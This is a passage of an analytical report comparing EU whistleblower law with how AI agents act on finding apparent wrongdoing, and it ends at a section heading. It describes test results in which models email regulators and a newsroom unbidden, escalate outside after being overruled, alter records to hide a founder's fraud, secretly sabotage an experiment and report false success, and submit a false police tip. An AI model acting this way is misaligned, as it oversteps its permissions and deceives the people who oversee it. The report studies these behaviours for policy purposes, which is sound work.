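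Rebegea and Terracol (2026) reached similar conclusions in *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?*, written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International and the Whistleblowing International Network. They had contributions from 19 national experts and examined court cases and the work of authorities as well as the statutes. According to Nowers's summary of their findings, courts rarely reinstate whistleblowers, compensation is often slow or capped, and penalties range from €15 to €1 million but tend to be low, if they are imposed at all. Authorities process few formally recognised reports.

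The two reviews are less independent of each other than they look. The Whistleblowing International Network took part in both, many of the same national experts contributed, and all the organisations involved campaign for stronger protection. But the Commission had already found many of the same faults in 2024, and it has no obvious reason to exaggerate faults in laws it is responsible for enforcing.

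The European Economic and Social Committee heard from a wider range of people. It consulted 84 organisations in all, and its members visited or held online meetings with organisations in Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania between February and March 2026. Of the 40 organisations that completed a questionnaire, only four represented businesses or employers, and 26 had experience of cases since the Directive took effect. In its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, the committee reached slightly more positive conclusions than the campaigners. It found that the new laws in the five countries had generally clarified the rules and strengthened reporting channels, but that major gaps remained in practice.

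The committee's work feeds into a larger Commission evaluation, which must consider whether to amend the Directive. EU legislators set a deadline of 17 December 2025 for the evaluation, but the Commission was still collecting answers to its questionnaire until 22 April 2026, according to *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026). Nowers expected the final report by the end of 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December. Transparency International opposes reopening the text. Its *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* argues that the main weaknesses lie in national law and practice, and that a revision could undermine existing protection.

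### France before and after 2022

France can be compared over time because it had a whistleblower law before the Directive and later changed the order of the routes. The 2016 law, Sapin II, required people to report in a strict sequence, starting inside the organisation. A law of March 2022 let workers go directly to an authority without reporting internally first.

Whistleblower complaints to the Défenseur des droits then rose from about 80 a year between 2017 and 2020 to more than 900 in 2025, according to its report *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte en France* (2026). The Défenseur des droits is an independent public body that directs whistleblowers to the right authority and supports them against retaliation.

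The timing of the rise in whistleblower complaints to France's Défenseur des droits only partly supports crediting the free choice of route. The Défenseur des droits puts the growth since 2022 at more than 70% a year, and complaints reached 519 in 2024, according to Modern Ghana's *Whistleblowing is on the rise in France*. That implies no more than about 180 complaints in 2022 (519 divided by 1.7 twice), so most of the increase came in the three years after the reform. The reform could still be the cause, since people may need time to learn about a new right, but the delay would also fit a gradual spread of awareness that had little to do with the order of the routes.

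The reform made many other changes at the same time. It extended protection to people who help a whistleblower and to colleagues or relatives who might suffer for the report. The government named external authorities to receive reports, and the Défenseur des droits gained a deputy and a separate department for whistleblowers. A legal manager at the Maison des lanceurs d'alerte, an association that supports whistleblowers, told reporters that trade unionists, lawyers and courts now know the system better.

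The figures also count requests for help rather than reports of wrongdoing. People come to the Défenseur des droits to ask where to report, or because they fear or have suffered retaliation. A rise could mean that more people are reporting, that more employers are punishing them, or that more of those punished know where to complain.

Denmark's experience supports the awareness explanation. Its authorities rebranded the national reporting scheme in 2023 and advertised it in three trade journals, with a scannable code. Reports rose significantly in 2024, although the whistleblower law had been in force since the end of 2021. The European Economic and Social Committee notes that the scheme itself attributed the rise to publicity. Nobody ran a controlled trial here either, but the rise suggests that a few advertisements can increase reporting without any change to the routes.

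The French reform made a difference to people who reported outside their organisation. The Défenseur des droits describes a ruling by the Paris administrative court of appeal that a public employer may not discipline someone for how they reported if they followed the law. A public servant can therefore skip the internal channel.

Going public remained riskier. A police officer reported misconduct by colleagues to the national police inspectorate, and his superiors gave him a formal warning for it. A few days later he told national media about the misconduct and the retaliation. The inspectorate had confirmed the misconduct months earlier, but nobody had yet punished the officers involved. His superiors disciplined him again for the interviews. Courts eventually annulled both sanctions as retaliation in separate proceedings, and the Défenseur des droits supported him in the second case.

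### How many reports authorities receive

Belgium's federal ombudsman opened 766 files on reports of wrongdoing in 2025, 645 about the private sector and 121 about the public sector, according to its *Résumé du rapport annuel 2025*. It opened another 60 files on protection from retaliation. It also counted 291 anonymous reports. If each had its own file, they would make up 38% of the 766, which suggests that many people still do not trust the confidentiality the law promises them.

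The French total counts people seeking help, while the Belgian total consists mostly of reports, so the two are not directly comparable. Neither total shows how many reports were investigated, how many described a real breach, or how many people received an answer within the legal time limit.

Better data are hard to find. Transparency International criticises governments for failing to collect and publish figures on cases and their outcomes, and the European Economic and Social Committee wants them to do so systematically. The authorities may not have enough staff to do this. Transparency International's *Whistleblowing authorities in Europe* describes institutions with limited resources and poor coordination, and the Défenseur des droits says the French authorities face a "crise de croissance" (crisis of growth) as they receive more and more reports.

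### Whether it helps to report internally first

French employers seem to receive few reports through their official channels, and the Défenseur des droits thinks that internal reporting may grow less than external reporting, though it acknowledges that it sees less of what happens inside companies. There could still be a lot of internal reporting, because people may be reporting without using the official channels. In France, a report to a supervisor can count as internal, and the Government Accountability Project believes that most information about wrongdoing is passed on this way, in the course of ordinary work.

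Interviews give a gloomier picture of what happens after someone reports. For the VoiceGuard project, researchers spoke to 16 whistleblowers and 32 lawyers, judges, psychologists and other professionals in six EU countries. Interviewees described internal channels that were "compliance theatre", where reports went unanswered, and organisations that responded first by trying to discredit the person who had complained. Luxembourg was an exception, according to Nowers's summary of the study. There, 80% of respondents felt that the recipient had handled their report professionally, and 60% felt protected from retaliation, against 12.5% in the other five countries.

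These percentages deserve little weight because the study included only 16 whistleblowers, and the Luxembourg figures could be based on as few as five. The sample probably also leans towards bad experiences, because someone whose manager fixed the problem quickly has little reason to talk to researchers and may not think of themselves as a whistleblower.

Individual cases show how internal reporting can fail, though not how often. One whistleblower, whom the Défenseur des droits quotes anonymously, was head of compliance at a multinational. During audits in Asia, he found false invoices, fictitious intermediaries and suitcases of cash for bribes. He wrote audit reports, alerted the executive committee, blocked suspicious payments and blacklisted intermediaries, but the bribery continued. He then took thousands of cross-checked documents to France's financial prosecutor, with help from two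 support organisations. The prosecutor investigated and the case ended in a settlement. In Czechia, Jan Benýšek, who headed the insolvency division at the justice ministry, raised concerns that his superior had interfered in professional exams. The government then abolished his position on the minister's recommendation, according to Transparency International's *EU Whistleblower Protection*.

The compliance officer's case can support either side of the argument about the order in which the routes should be used. His internal reports did not stop the bribery, so a rule that made him keep reporting internally for any longer would have done harm. But during the years he spent on those reports, he also gathered the evidence that made the prosecutor take him seriously, and the reports showed that the executives already knew about the bribery.

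To find out whether internal reporting usually helps, researchers would need to compare similar breaches reported by different routes. The nine states that restrict direct external reporting could provide part of that comparison if governments published what happened to the reports. Until they do, the case for reporting internally first rests mostly on the legislators' 2019 reasoning that people close to a problem can fix it fastest. That reasoning is plausible when a batch of food is mislabelled, but much less plausible when a company depends on bribes.

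### Which findings apply to AI agents

Much of this evidence is about fear, which explains why people stay silent or report anonymously, and why they might avoid a channel that their manager can read. The French increase is a poor basis for predicting how often agents would report if they were free to contact an authority, because it happened after some of the workers' reasons for holding back had weakened. An agent's reports would depend on its instructions, its access to files and its rate of false alarms.

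Reports from AI agents would also strain the authorities. The 1,090 mostly false flags in the invented example outnumber all the reports on which Belgium's ombudsman opened files in 2025, so a single widely used agent that wrote directly to authorities could double the workload of an office like that. Human reports can be unsuitable for other reasons. The Défenseur des droits' most common reason for refusing to certify someone as a whistleblower is that they are complaining about harm to themselves. An agent compiling test results has no such grievance.

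Conflicts of interest in the internal channel are a problem whether a person or an AI agent writes the report. The Government Accountability Project found that only nine states clearly require the people who run reporting channels to be independent, and ten scored zero. If the wrongdoer or a friend reads the reports, they can use an agent's list of file names to find and delete the evidence. A deployer should therefore check who reads the reports before connecting an agent to the channel, even if the channel complies with national law.

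Organisations can also discredit an agent more easily than a person. A manager who wants to dismiss a person's complaint has to attack their competence or motives, and may face a claim of retaliation. With an agent, the manager can say the software made a mistake, which will often be true. The internal reviewer should have to compare the files before closing the report, because that explanation is too convenient to accept without evidence.

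Loyalty and career risk make people slower to report, but also give them reasons to try other solutions first. The compliance officer had a career to lose and knew the executives, so he spent a long time trying to stop the bribery from within. Copying the Directive's order of routes would not make an agent that patient. It would need instructions on how many internal attempts to make, and with whom.

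The weakness of national remedies may be the most important finding for anyone designing a rule for agents, even though an agent can't be dismissed. If the agent may only report internally, an employee has to decide whether to take its findings to an authority or a newspaper. Where the rules on proof and reinstatement are weak, some employees will decide the risk is too great and keep the findings to themselves.

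A deployer can reduce that risk by promising in writing not to penalise anyone for escalating an agent's report, and by paying for independent legal advice for anyone considering it. The agent can help by telling the employee to check national law before writing to an authority. In Finland or Portugal, for instance, an employee who relies on the Directive's text alone could choose a route that national law does not protect.

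## What AI agents have done on finding apparent wrongdoing

In tests, AI models that found apparent wrongdoing have sometimes written to a regulator before the user could reply, and sometimes helped to hide the evidence. Most of what is known comes from simulations. In one case from July 2026, a model's message reached a real police force, but the model was not reporting suspected wrongdoing.

### The email to the drug regulator

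Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a document describing how the company had tested the model. In one test, the model worked as an information management assistant at a simulated pharmaceutical company. While handling a simple question from a simulated user, it found documents about a plan to falsify the safety data from a drug trial.

The documents left little room for an innocent explanation. According to the model's summary, a memo described a plan to report only 87 of the 142 serious adverse events recorded in the trial and to describe three deaths as unrelated to the drug. The company would destroy the original data on 14 November, just over two weeks before sending the false figures to the regulator. Board minutes recorded the board's approval of the plan.

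The system prompt, the model's standing instructions, told Claude to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. Claude sent one email to the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, copying the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and the newsroom ProPublica. Claude listed the evidence, offered testimony, and signed the email as an AI assistant. Anthropic's account mentions no attempt to raise the matter inside the company first.

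A prompt like that is close to an instruction to take drastic action, so the test is poor evidence of what the model would do in an ordinary office. But Anthropic saw similar, somewhat milder behaviour under subtler prompts. It also ran a classifier over 414 test conversations to find surprising high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. The classifier found 58 cases for Opus 4, 36 for its sister model Claude Sonnet 4, and 45 and 42 for two older models. These counts cover much more than whistleblowing and depend on which scenarios the testers chose, but they suggest that the tendency predates Opus 4.

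VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* reported that the finding caused a backlash. Anthropic thought such whistleblowing was perhaps appropriate in principle but could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. The published example doesn't show how serious that risk is, because the simulated executives were plainly guilty. The agent at the food company, by contrast, has two sets of figures and no memo explaining them.

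### SnitchBench

The developer Theo Browne built a benchmark called SnitchBench to test whether other models would do the same. Willison (2025), in *Recreating Theo’s SnitchBench with LLM*, thought it helped show that the behaviour was less specific to Claude than people had assumed.

The benchmark is again set at a fictional drug company, Veridian Healthcare, that falsifies trial results. According to dev.ua's *Whistleblower Champion*, each model receives four internal documents, each more incriminating than the last, and can use email or a command line. The benchmark records whether the model contacts the authorities or the media. Willison reports a 77.8% rate of contacting the government in a version that told models to act boldly.

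Browne tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, and it contacted the authorities every time, according to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*. Martelletti, in *What Happens When Your AI Assistant Starts Snitching?*, adds that Grok 4 also contacted the media in 80% of runs and that Claude Opus 4 contacted the authorities in 90%. This post is a weak source because Martelletti calls the prompt neutral but also says the benchmark instructs models to act in the interest of public welfare, which is a fairly strong hint to report wrongdoing.

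A larger problem is that Veridian is always guilty. A model that reports every company it works for would score the same as one that can tell fraud from an honest correction, so a high score is not evidence of good judgment. To measure false alarms, the benchmark would need a version in which Veridian is innocent, with equally odd figures and an explanation in a file that the model has to look for.

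It is also hard to tell how far the results apply to ordinary offices. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* calls for a measure of how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act on its own, so that researchers could compare their test prompts with the ones businesses write.

### An agent overruled by the chief executive

The simulated AI company in the July 2026 study by Lynch and colleagues is a better test of the order of reporting, because the agent had colleagues to tell. Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, assisted a fictional Anthropic safety team. Its system prompt told it to be helpful and honest and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard".

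The company was about to announce that its new model could withstand a particular jailbreak, which tries to get round a model's safeguards by feeding it many examples of bad behaviour. The company claimed that the model resisted 150 examples, but Atlas found an older test in which the same model had failed at 15. If that was the right comparison, the company was greatly overstating the model's safety.

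The evaluations lead asked Atlas to move the old results into a personal archive. Atlas refused and took the matter past the team lead to the fictional chief executive. When he decided to go ahead with the launch, Atlas replied that it respected his decision. It tried to report outside the company only after the launch, once the evaluations lead had resigned and the old files had disappeared. The system blocked its email to an outside audit team, so Atlas contacted the junior researcher. The researcher's post led researchers at other companies to ask for a new test.

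Atlas warned the employee about the risk to her career and wrote that it was not asking her to be a whistleblower, but it also told her that the evidence might soon vanish and that outsiders were relying on the misleading result. Lynch and colleagues saw real moral conflict in its written reasoning, not calculated manipulation, though a frightened employee would have felt the pressure either way.

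Maury Shenk, who runs the AI alignment company Ordinary Wisdom, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can construct such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. He also said that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to portray AI as very dangerous, because it presents itself as the company best placed to deal with the danger.

The set-up partly bears out the first criticism. Atlas's invented history of successful complaints made the one failure stand out, and the resignation and missing files then made a cover-up the obvious explanation. The researchers also placed an outside audit team and a channel shared with other companies in plain view. But another AI model played all the human characters and was instructed not to suggest or hint at going outside the company, so that idea came from Atlas. The case is good evidence that a model can continue after an explicit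 refusal from the top of the company, but very weak evidence of how often that would happen.

### How often models went outside

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside without permission. They did the same with the scenario of the startup founder who had moved money to his own account, but there they counted the runs in which the model altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against him. GPT-5.5 judged the transcripts from both scenarios.

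| Model | Sent information outside (of 20 runs) | Altered records for the founder (of 20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 |
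| DeepSeek V4 | 1 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 17 |

Models sent information outside in 9 of 260 runs, or about 3.5%. The differences between models in that column mean little because, by Lynch and colleagues' method for error bars, three runs in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 5% to 36%, and none in 20 with a rate up to 16%.

The count also excludes information that a person sends with the model's help, which is how the information got out in the main case. Opus 4.5, the model in that case, scored zero, partly because the researchers had revised the scenario. Earlier versions with a more active human go-between had produced higher rates. In other runs, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro went further than Atlas, for instance by emailing internal test data directly to a journalist or government contacts.

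These rates are far below SnitchBench's, but that doesn't show newer models are more restrained. A misreported test result is less alarming than dead patients, and Atlas had a chief executive who had looked at the evidence and said no. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. A fair comparison would run the same scenario on old and new models.

The second column is more worrying for the food company. Models altered the founder's records in 119 of 260 runs (46%). The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the founder asked for the changes and nobody asked Atlas to contact outsiders. But if someone in the quality department is guilty, the food company should expect a user who wants to hide awkward figures. A deployer that watches only for emails to regulators could miss this more common failure.

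The same model can also act differently from run to run. In different runs of the founder scenario, GPT-5.5 helped with the misleading notice, refused to send it, or warned the investors without telling the founder. A deployer therefore can't safely predict the agent's behavior from one good run.

### The tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One of the pages described the murder and had a form for tips.

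Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip. Claude wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Claude asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

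Claude was completing a task rather than reporting a real suspicion. Anthropic concluded that Claude had apparently been producing example content and had not been trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but said further analysis might change this view. The test instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

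The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and notified the police department on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this case and the others it disclosed had "minimal real-world impact". It has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

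The Philadelphia tip had little impact, partly because the spam filter caught it. A tip with a name and a plausible detail might have got through, and a detective could have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist. The police also could not have known from the tip that software wrote it, whereas Claude Opus 4 had signed its email as an AI.

A rule against whistleblowing might not have prevented this, because the model was not blowing the whistle on anyone. A technical block on submitting forms to public authorities would have stopped it, whatever the model thought it was doing. The case is also the opposite of the risk that an agent mistakes a test company for a real one, because here the model used a real website as material for an exercise.

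### Which of the Directive's routes the agents used

The Directive's routes are a useful standard for judging what these agents did. The table leaves out SnitchBench, which counts contacts with outsiders and was not designed to test the order of reporting.

| Case | Inside the organisation | Outside it | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company | No attempt described | Three authorities and a newsroom, in one email | Nobody had the chance to refuse |
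| AI company | Three levels, up to the chief executive | Outside auditors (blocked), then other companies' researchers through an employee | Accepted at first, then went outside |
| Startup founder | The lawyer handling the closure | Investors | Continued after the founder told it to stop |
| Philadelphia police | None | A police tip form | There was no concern to refuse |

At the drug company, Claude skipped the internal route, as the Directive allows a human employee to do. Claude also copied in ProPublica, which is harder to defend. An employee might have qualified to go public because the company planned to destroy the data, but publicity was a poor way to save it. A reporter's phone call could have led the executives to destroy the data early, before the regulators could act.

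Atlas came closer to the order that the EU's legislators encourage, because it tried three levels of the company first. It then skipped the competent authority and approached auditors and researchers at other companies. The options it gave the junior researcher did not include a regulator.

Atlas warned her that she might lose her job, but it didn't point her to a reporting route that might have protected it. If she had worked in the EU, her post might have fitted none of the Directive's three routes, because other companies' researchers are not a competent authority and a channel that only they can read is not clearly the public domain. She could then have lost the Directive's protection.

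The chief executive's refusal settled the matter only until the launch. The resignation and the missing files were new information that might also have led a careful employee to reopen the question. But people resign for many reasons, and files go missing in ordinary clean-ups. Atlas could have raised the new facts internally again, for example with the board, before treating them as proof of a cover-up.

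In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an experiment after its objections were rejected, which was worse than making an unauthorised report. It was working on a research project at a fictional version of Google DeepMind and objected twice to an experiment that it thought would stop another model from withdrawing its consent to training. The project lead restricted its posting permissions and told it the decision was final. Gemini then secretly changed the experiment so that it had no effect, and reported a routine success. It intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs of the simulation and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

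The Directive has no route for this, because the agent told nobody. A company at least learns from an unwanted email to a regulator that its agent disagrees, but this research team would have relied on a false result. Gemini's reasoning suggests that it chose secrecy because it expected open resistance to fail. The other models' behavior is evidence against treating this as a reason to let overruled agents report externally. In the same scenario, ten of them never hid an intervention in 200 runs, and one other hid an intervention in one of 20 runs. Many of them still blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but they told the team.

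## Whether an AI agent may report outside without permission

Nobody at the simulated AI company gave Atlas permission to contact outside researchers. The Directive protects human whistleblowers who report to an authority without their employer's permission. People who write rules for AI agents disagree about whether an agent should also be free to report without permission.

OpenAI forbids AI agents from reporting to outside recipients without permission. Others would let agents report through approved channels, or even require them to. An agent has permission if the deployer or the law has approved the recipient in advance. A report to an outside recipient that the agent chooses itself is unauthorised.

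### OpenAI's prohibition

The clearest ban is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. Its "No other objectives" section allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions. The model must not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and OpenAI gives whistleblowing as an example. Neither the deployer nor the user can override this section.

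OpenAI added the section in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). It has updated the Model Spec twice since the October 2025 version, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its notes on those updates list no change to the whistleblowing rule, but both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe.

The ban means the agent may not decide on its own to write to the food safety authority. If the food company tells it to send unexplained discrepancies to the compliance office, doing so is part of its job, and the same is presumably true if the company tells it to notify the authority. OpenAI also tells its models to minimize side effects such as sending emails, and to treat those effects as real even if they suspect they are being tested.

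OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company wants models to follow instructions instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. A model also rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation.

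The point about missing context is the stronger of these for reporting. Selling contaminated food is illegal, and nobody needs a disputed moral theory to object to it. But an agent that hasn't seen the retest records can't tell whether anyone broke the law.

Anthropic has taken a similar view of its own models. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic calls whistleblowing unintended behaviour. Anthropic also advises against giving the model powerful tools where it may see what looks like evidence of serious wrongdoing by an institution. The food company's agent, with its email account and laboratory files, is in nearly that situation.

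A written ban doesn't guarantee that a model will comply. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In one run of the startup simulation, GPT-5.5 warned the investors without telling the founder.

### The developer's staff choose instead

Under the Model Spec, OpenAI may still report users. Automated systems look for breaches of its usage policies. After human review, the company may refer a case to the police if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, still provide for monitoring and review. The developer's staff therefore decide whether to tell anyone and whom, so the model does not choose a recipient.

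Staff can consult experts and answer questions from the police, but they can also make the wrong decision. In June 2025 OpenAI's system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), and the company banned the account without telling the police. In February 2026 the user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, that killed eight people.

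O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" it required before referring an account. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. It would have referred the account under the new criteria. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, the German broadcaster DW reported.

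The case only weakly supports letting the model contact the police itself. The posts had already reached people who could act on them, and those people applied too high a threshold for reporting. A model with the same threshold would not have reported the posts either, and one with a much lower threshold would probably have reported many users who were writing fiction or venting anger.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much difference the new criteria made, or how many of the referred users posed a real threat. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

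Some reports go to a fixed recipient. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child exploitation cases. Anthropic also reports users. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), a woman in Florida faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

None of this helps much with the altered contamination figures. The monitoring is designed to catch users who break the developer's policies, and the employee at the food company only asked for a table, so the developer's staff would probably never see the case. For wrongdoing at work, the ban mostly leaves it to whoever reads the agent's output, usually the user, to decide who receives a report.

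### Permission through approved channels

*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes letting an agent report misconduct without going through the user, at least inside AI companies. Its draft wording for a model's rules tells the agent to use whistleblowing channels "as appropriate" to report misconduct listed in the company's whistleblowing policy, such as theft, sabotage of AI research, and violations of the company's security policies or safety framework. The reports would go to the company's whistleblowing reviewers.

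Before reporting, the agent would consider how likely and how serious the misconduct is, and whether an employee might have context that it lacks. It would also consider whether it can investigate without alerting a suspect, and how long investigating would keep it from its task. In one example, someone has changed a safety test to skip three cases, with the note "remove flaky tests". The agent finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests have replaced the old ones, so it doesn't file a report. Looking for a retest at the food company is the same kind of check.

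The essay's best argument is that developers have never tried to make models good at whistleblowing, so the mistakes models make when they blow the whistle by accident are poor evidence of what they could do after training. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it yet. The essay calls for evaluations and asks whether anyone can define the correct answers to measure against. It recommends acting on the reports as little as possible until reviewers know how reliable they are.

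Approved channels also need independent recipients. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted in December 2025 that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels for its own employees ran through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. An agent's report about the company would raise the same conflict of interest if it went to that team.

The essay leaves open when an agent should use an outside channel. Internal channels can fail if senior managers are involved in the wrongdoing, but outside reports could reveal company secrets, and unreliable ones could bring unwarranted scrutiny. A company could adopt both the essay's internal channel and OpenAI's ban, because an agent that uses an approved channel is following instructions.

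### A duty to escalate

Slavkovik and colleagues go further and argue that in some contexts an agent's role gives it a duty to escalate evidence of severe wrongdoing by those who make or deploy it. It must also not obstruct people who want to blow the whistle. The duty can include reporting to a regulator, but only through authorised channels. They reject "random snitching", such as emailing whichever authority the agent picks.

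Their case rests partly on how much more companies know about their software than users do. They cite studies of website consent banners, which found that some sites collected data even when visitors had not agreed. An individual visitor could hardly discover this alone, but software that detected it could inform the company first, then an auditor if nothing changed, and eventually the users and regulators.

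Unlike a permission, a duty to report gives developers a reason to train agents to report doubtful cases, because silence would count as a failure. The authority or the compliance office would then have to read those reports. The Directive does not require even people to report, and they usually know their workplace better than an agent does.

It is also unclear who would be held responsible for a breach of the duty, since an agent cannot pay a fine. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that the law has not settled who is liable for a wrongful report, and they ask whether the Directive protects people who delegate whistleblowing to software. They also concede that their proposal is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing. This makes the proposal easier to defend, because an auditor has a defined job and can do it without defying an employer.

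### Mistakes that repeat across copies

A high error rate is a reason against authorised outside reports as well as unauthorised ones, because permission doesn't make an accusation more accurate. But an approved channel can include a reviewer, whom an agent bypasses if it picks its own recipient. In the invented example of 1,000,000 tasks, the reviewer raised the share of correct flags from 8% to 62%. The error-rate objection would also weaken if agents became more accurate. *AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests aiming for agents that are no worse than human whistleblowers, but that may not be enough if agents report far more often than humans do.

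Agents also differ from people in how their mistakes are distributed. Suppose 10,000 food companies adopt a retest policy that makes their records look tampered with. Each has a clerk with an independent 1% chance of mistaking the policy for tampering and writing to the authority. The authority can expect about 100 mistaken reports, and the number will almost certainly be between 60 and 140.

Suppose copies of one model replace the clerks, and there is a 1% chance that the model misreads the policy everywhere. The expected number of mistaken reports is still 100, but the authority has a 99% chance of receiving none and a 1% chance of receiving 10,000. It could plan for 100 mistaken reports but not for 10,000 in one week, and it might take that many as proof of fraud across the whole industry. Real agents would fall between these two cases, since their files and instructions differ and the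 same model can act differently from run to run.

This problem is worse for unauthorised reporting. Whoever runs an approved channel can notice the pattern, hold the reports and ask the developer to correct the model, but nobody can do that if each copy has written to a recipient it chose itself.

A ban has a similar problem, because it also applies to every copy. If 10,000 copies found real tampering and obeyed the ban, none would report it, whereas a few of 10,000 clerks probably would, even against orders.

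### Whether people would stop confiding in agents

A quality manager who is unsure whether a retest policy is legal may ask an agent before asking a lawyer. If the question could lead to a report to the authority, the manager might ask nobody and keep the policy. This risk counts against all outside reporting, including reporting through approved channels. But a narrow, published rule should deter fewer questions than an agent's own judgment would, because people can find out in advance what the rule covers.

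There is little evidence on how large the effect would be. Developers already pass on some of what users write, but it is hard to predict from about 200 referrals a quarter how office workers would react to an agent that reported accounting fraud.

Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about users separately from whistleblowing on a company. They start from a duty of confidentiality like a doctor's, which has justified exceptions. They discuss a smart speaker that records the planning of a terrorist attack, and a smart house that detects the smell of marijuana in a teenager's room and calls the police. They want governments to decide what such devices may report, and they favour very strong privacy in the home.

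*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that the additional loss of privacy would be small, because AI companies already plan extensive monitoring and the agent would see only what its permissions allow. That may be true of a company guarding its most valuable models, but it is less convincing for the food company, where employees may have no reason to expect such monitoring.

### Whether refusing is enough

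Refusing to help can make outside reporting unnecessary when the wrongdoing depends on the agent. If a manager needs an agent to falsify thousands of records, a refusal may stop the fraud, and another copy of the agent should refuse too. But models in the startup simulation altered the founder's records in almost half the runs, so developers can't yet count on refusal.

At the food company, someone changed the figures before the agent opened the files. The agent can refuse to repeat the changed figures in its table, but refusing won't get the food recalled. Someone still has to learn about the discrepancy, though that person can be inside the company.

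*AIs as Whistleblowers* also raises the possibility that an agent could carry out a harmful instruction and report it afterwards. This would avoid alerting the user, but the agent would do real damage in the hope that someone read its report in time. That risk would not be worth taking at the food company.

### When nobody is left to speak up

The best argument for letting agents report outside is that they are replacing people who might have done so. Suppose four clerks used to compile the food company's test results, and now one employee does it with an agent. The company has lost three people who could have noticed the altered figures and reported them to the authority. *AIs as Whistleblowers* similarly argues that as agents take over research at AI companies, staff may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot misconduct.

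Most of what those clerks would have done doesn't require an outside report. A journalist writing in Transformer found that almost all the whistleblowers he worked with had tried an official channel before approaching the media or legislators. He would not have met those whose employers fixed the problem, so the share who start inside may be even higher. An agent with a good internal channel could do much of the same, and a human case owner could take the matter to the authority if the company ignored the agent's report.

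But the company has to set up that channel and appoint that person. *AIs as Whistleblowers* acknowledges that companies have little incentive to deploy an agent that might report on them and suggests that regulation may be necessary. Without regulation, the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to give permission.

A guilty director's refusal deserves no respect from a human clerk, but a defender of unauthorised reporting can't simply extend that argument to an AI agent. An agent that may ignore its limits whenever it decides that the people who set them are corrupt is only as safe as that decision is reliable, and a forged email could be enough to convince it. In the simulated research project, Gemini sabotaged the experiment after making a similar judgment about its project lead. This objection applies only to unauthorised reporting, because an agent using an approved channel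 doesn't have to decide whether its superiors have lost the right to give it orders.

Legislators could remove the director's veto without letting the agent report outside on its own. They could require companies that use agents on food safety records to name an independent person who sees every unresolved report and may send it to the authority. Until they do, a ban on unauthorised reporting will leave some breaches hidden in companies where the agent is the only honest witness. That is a real loss, but at present it is probably smaller than the harm from agents that decide for themselves where to send reports.

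## Writing the tiers as a rule for an AI agent

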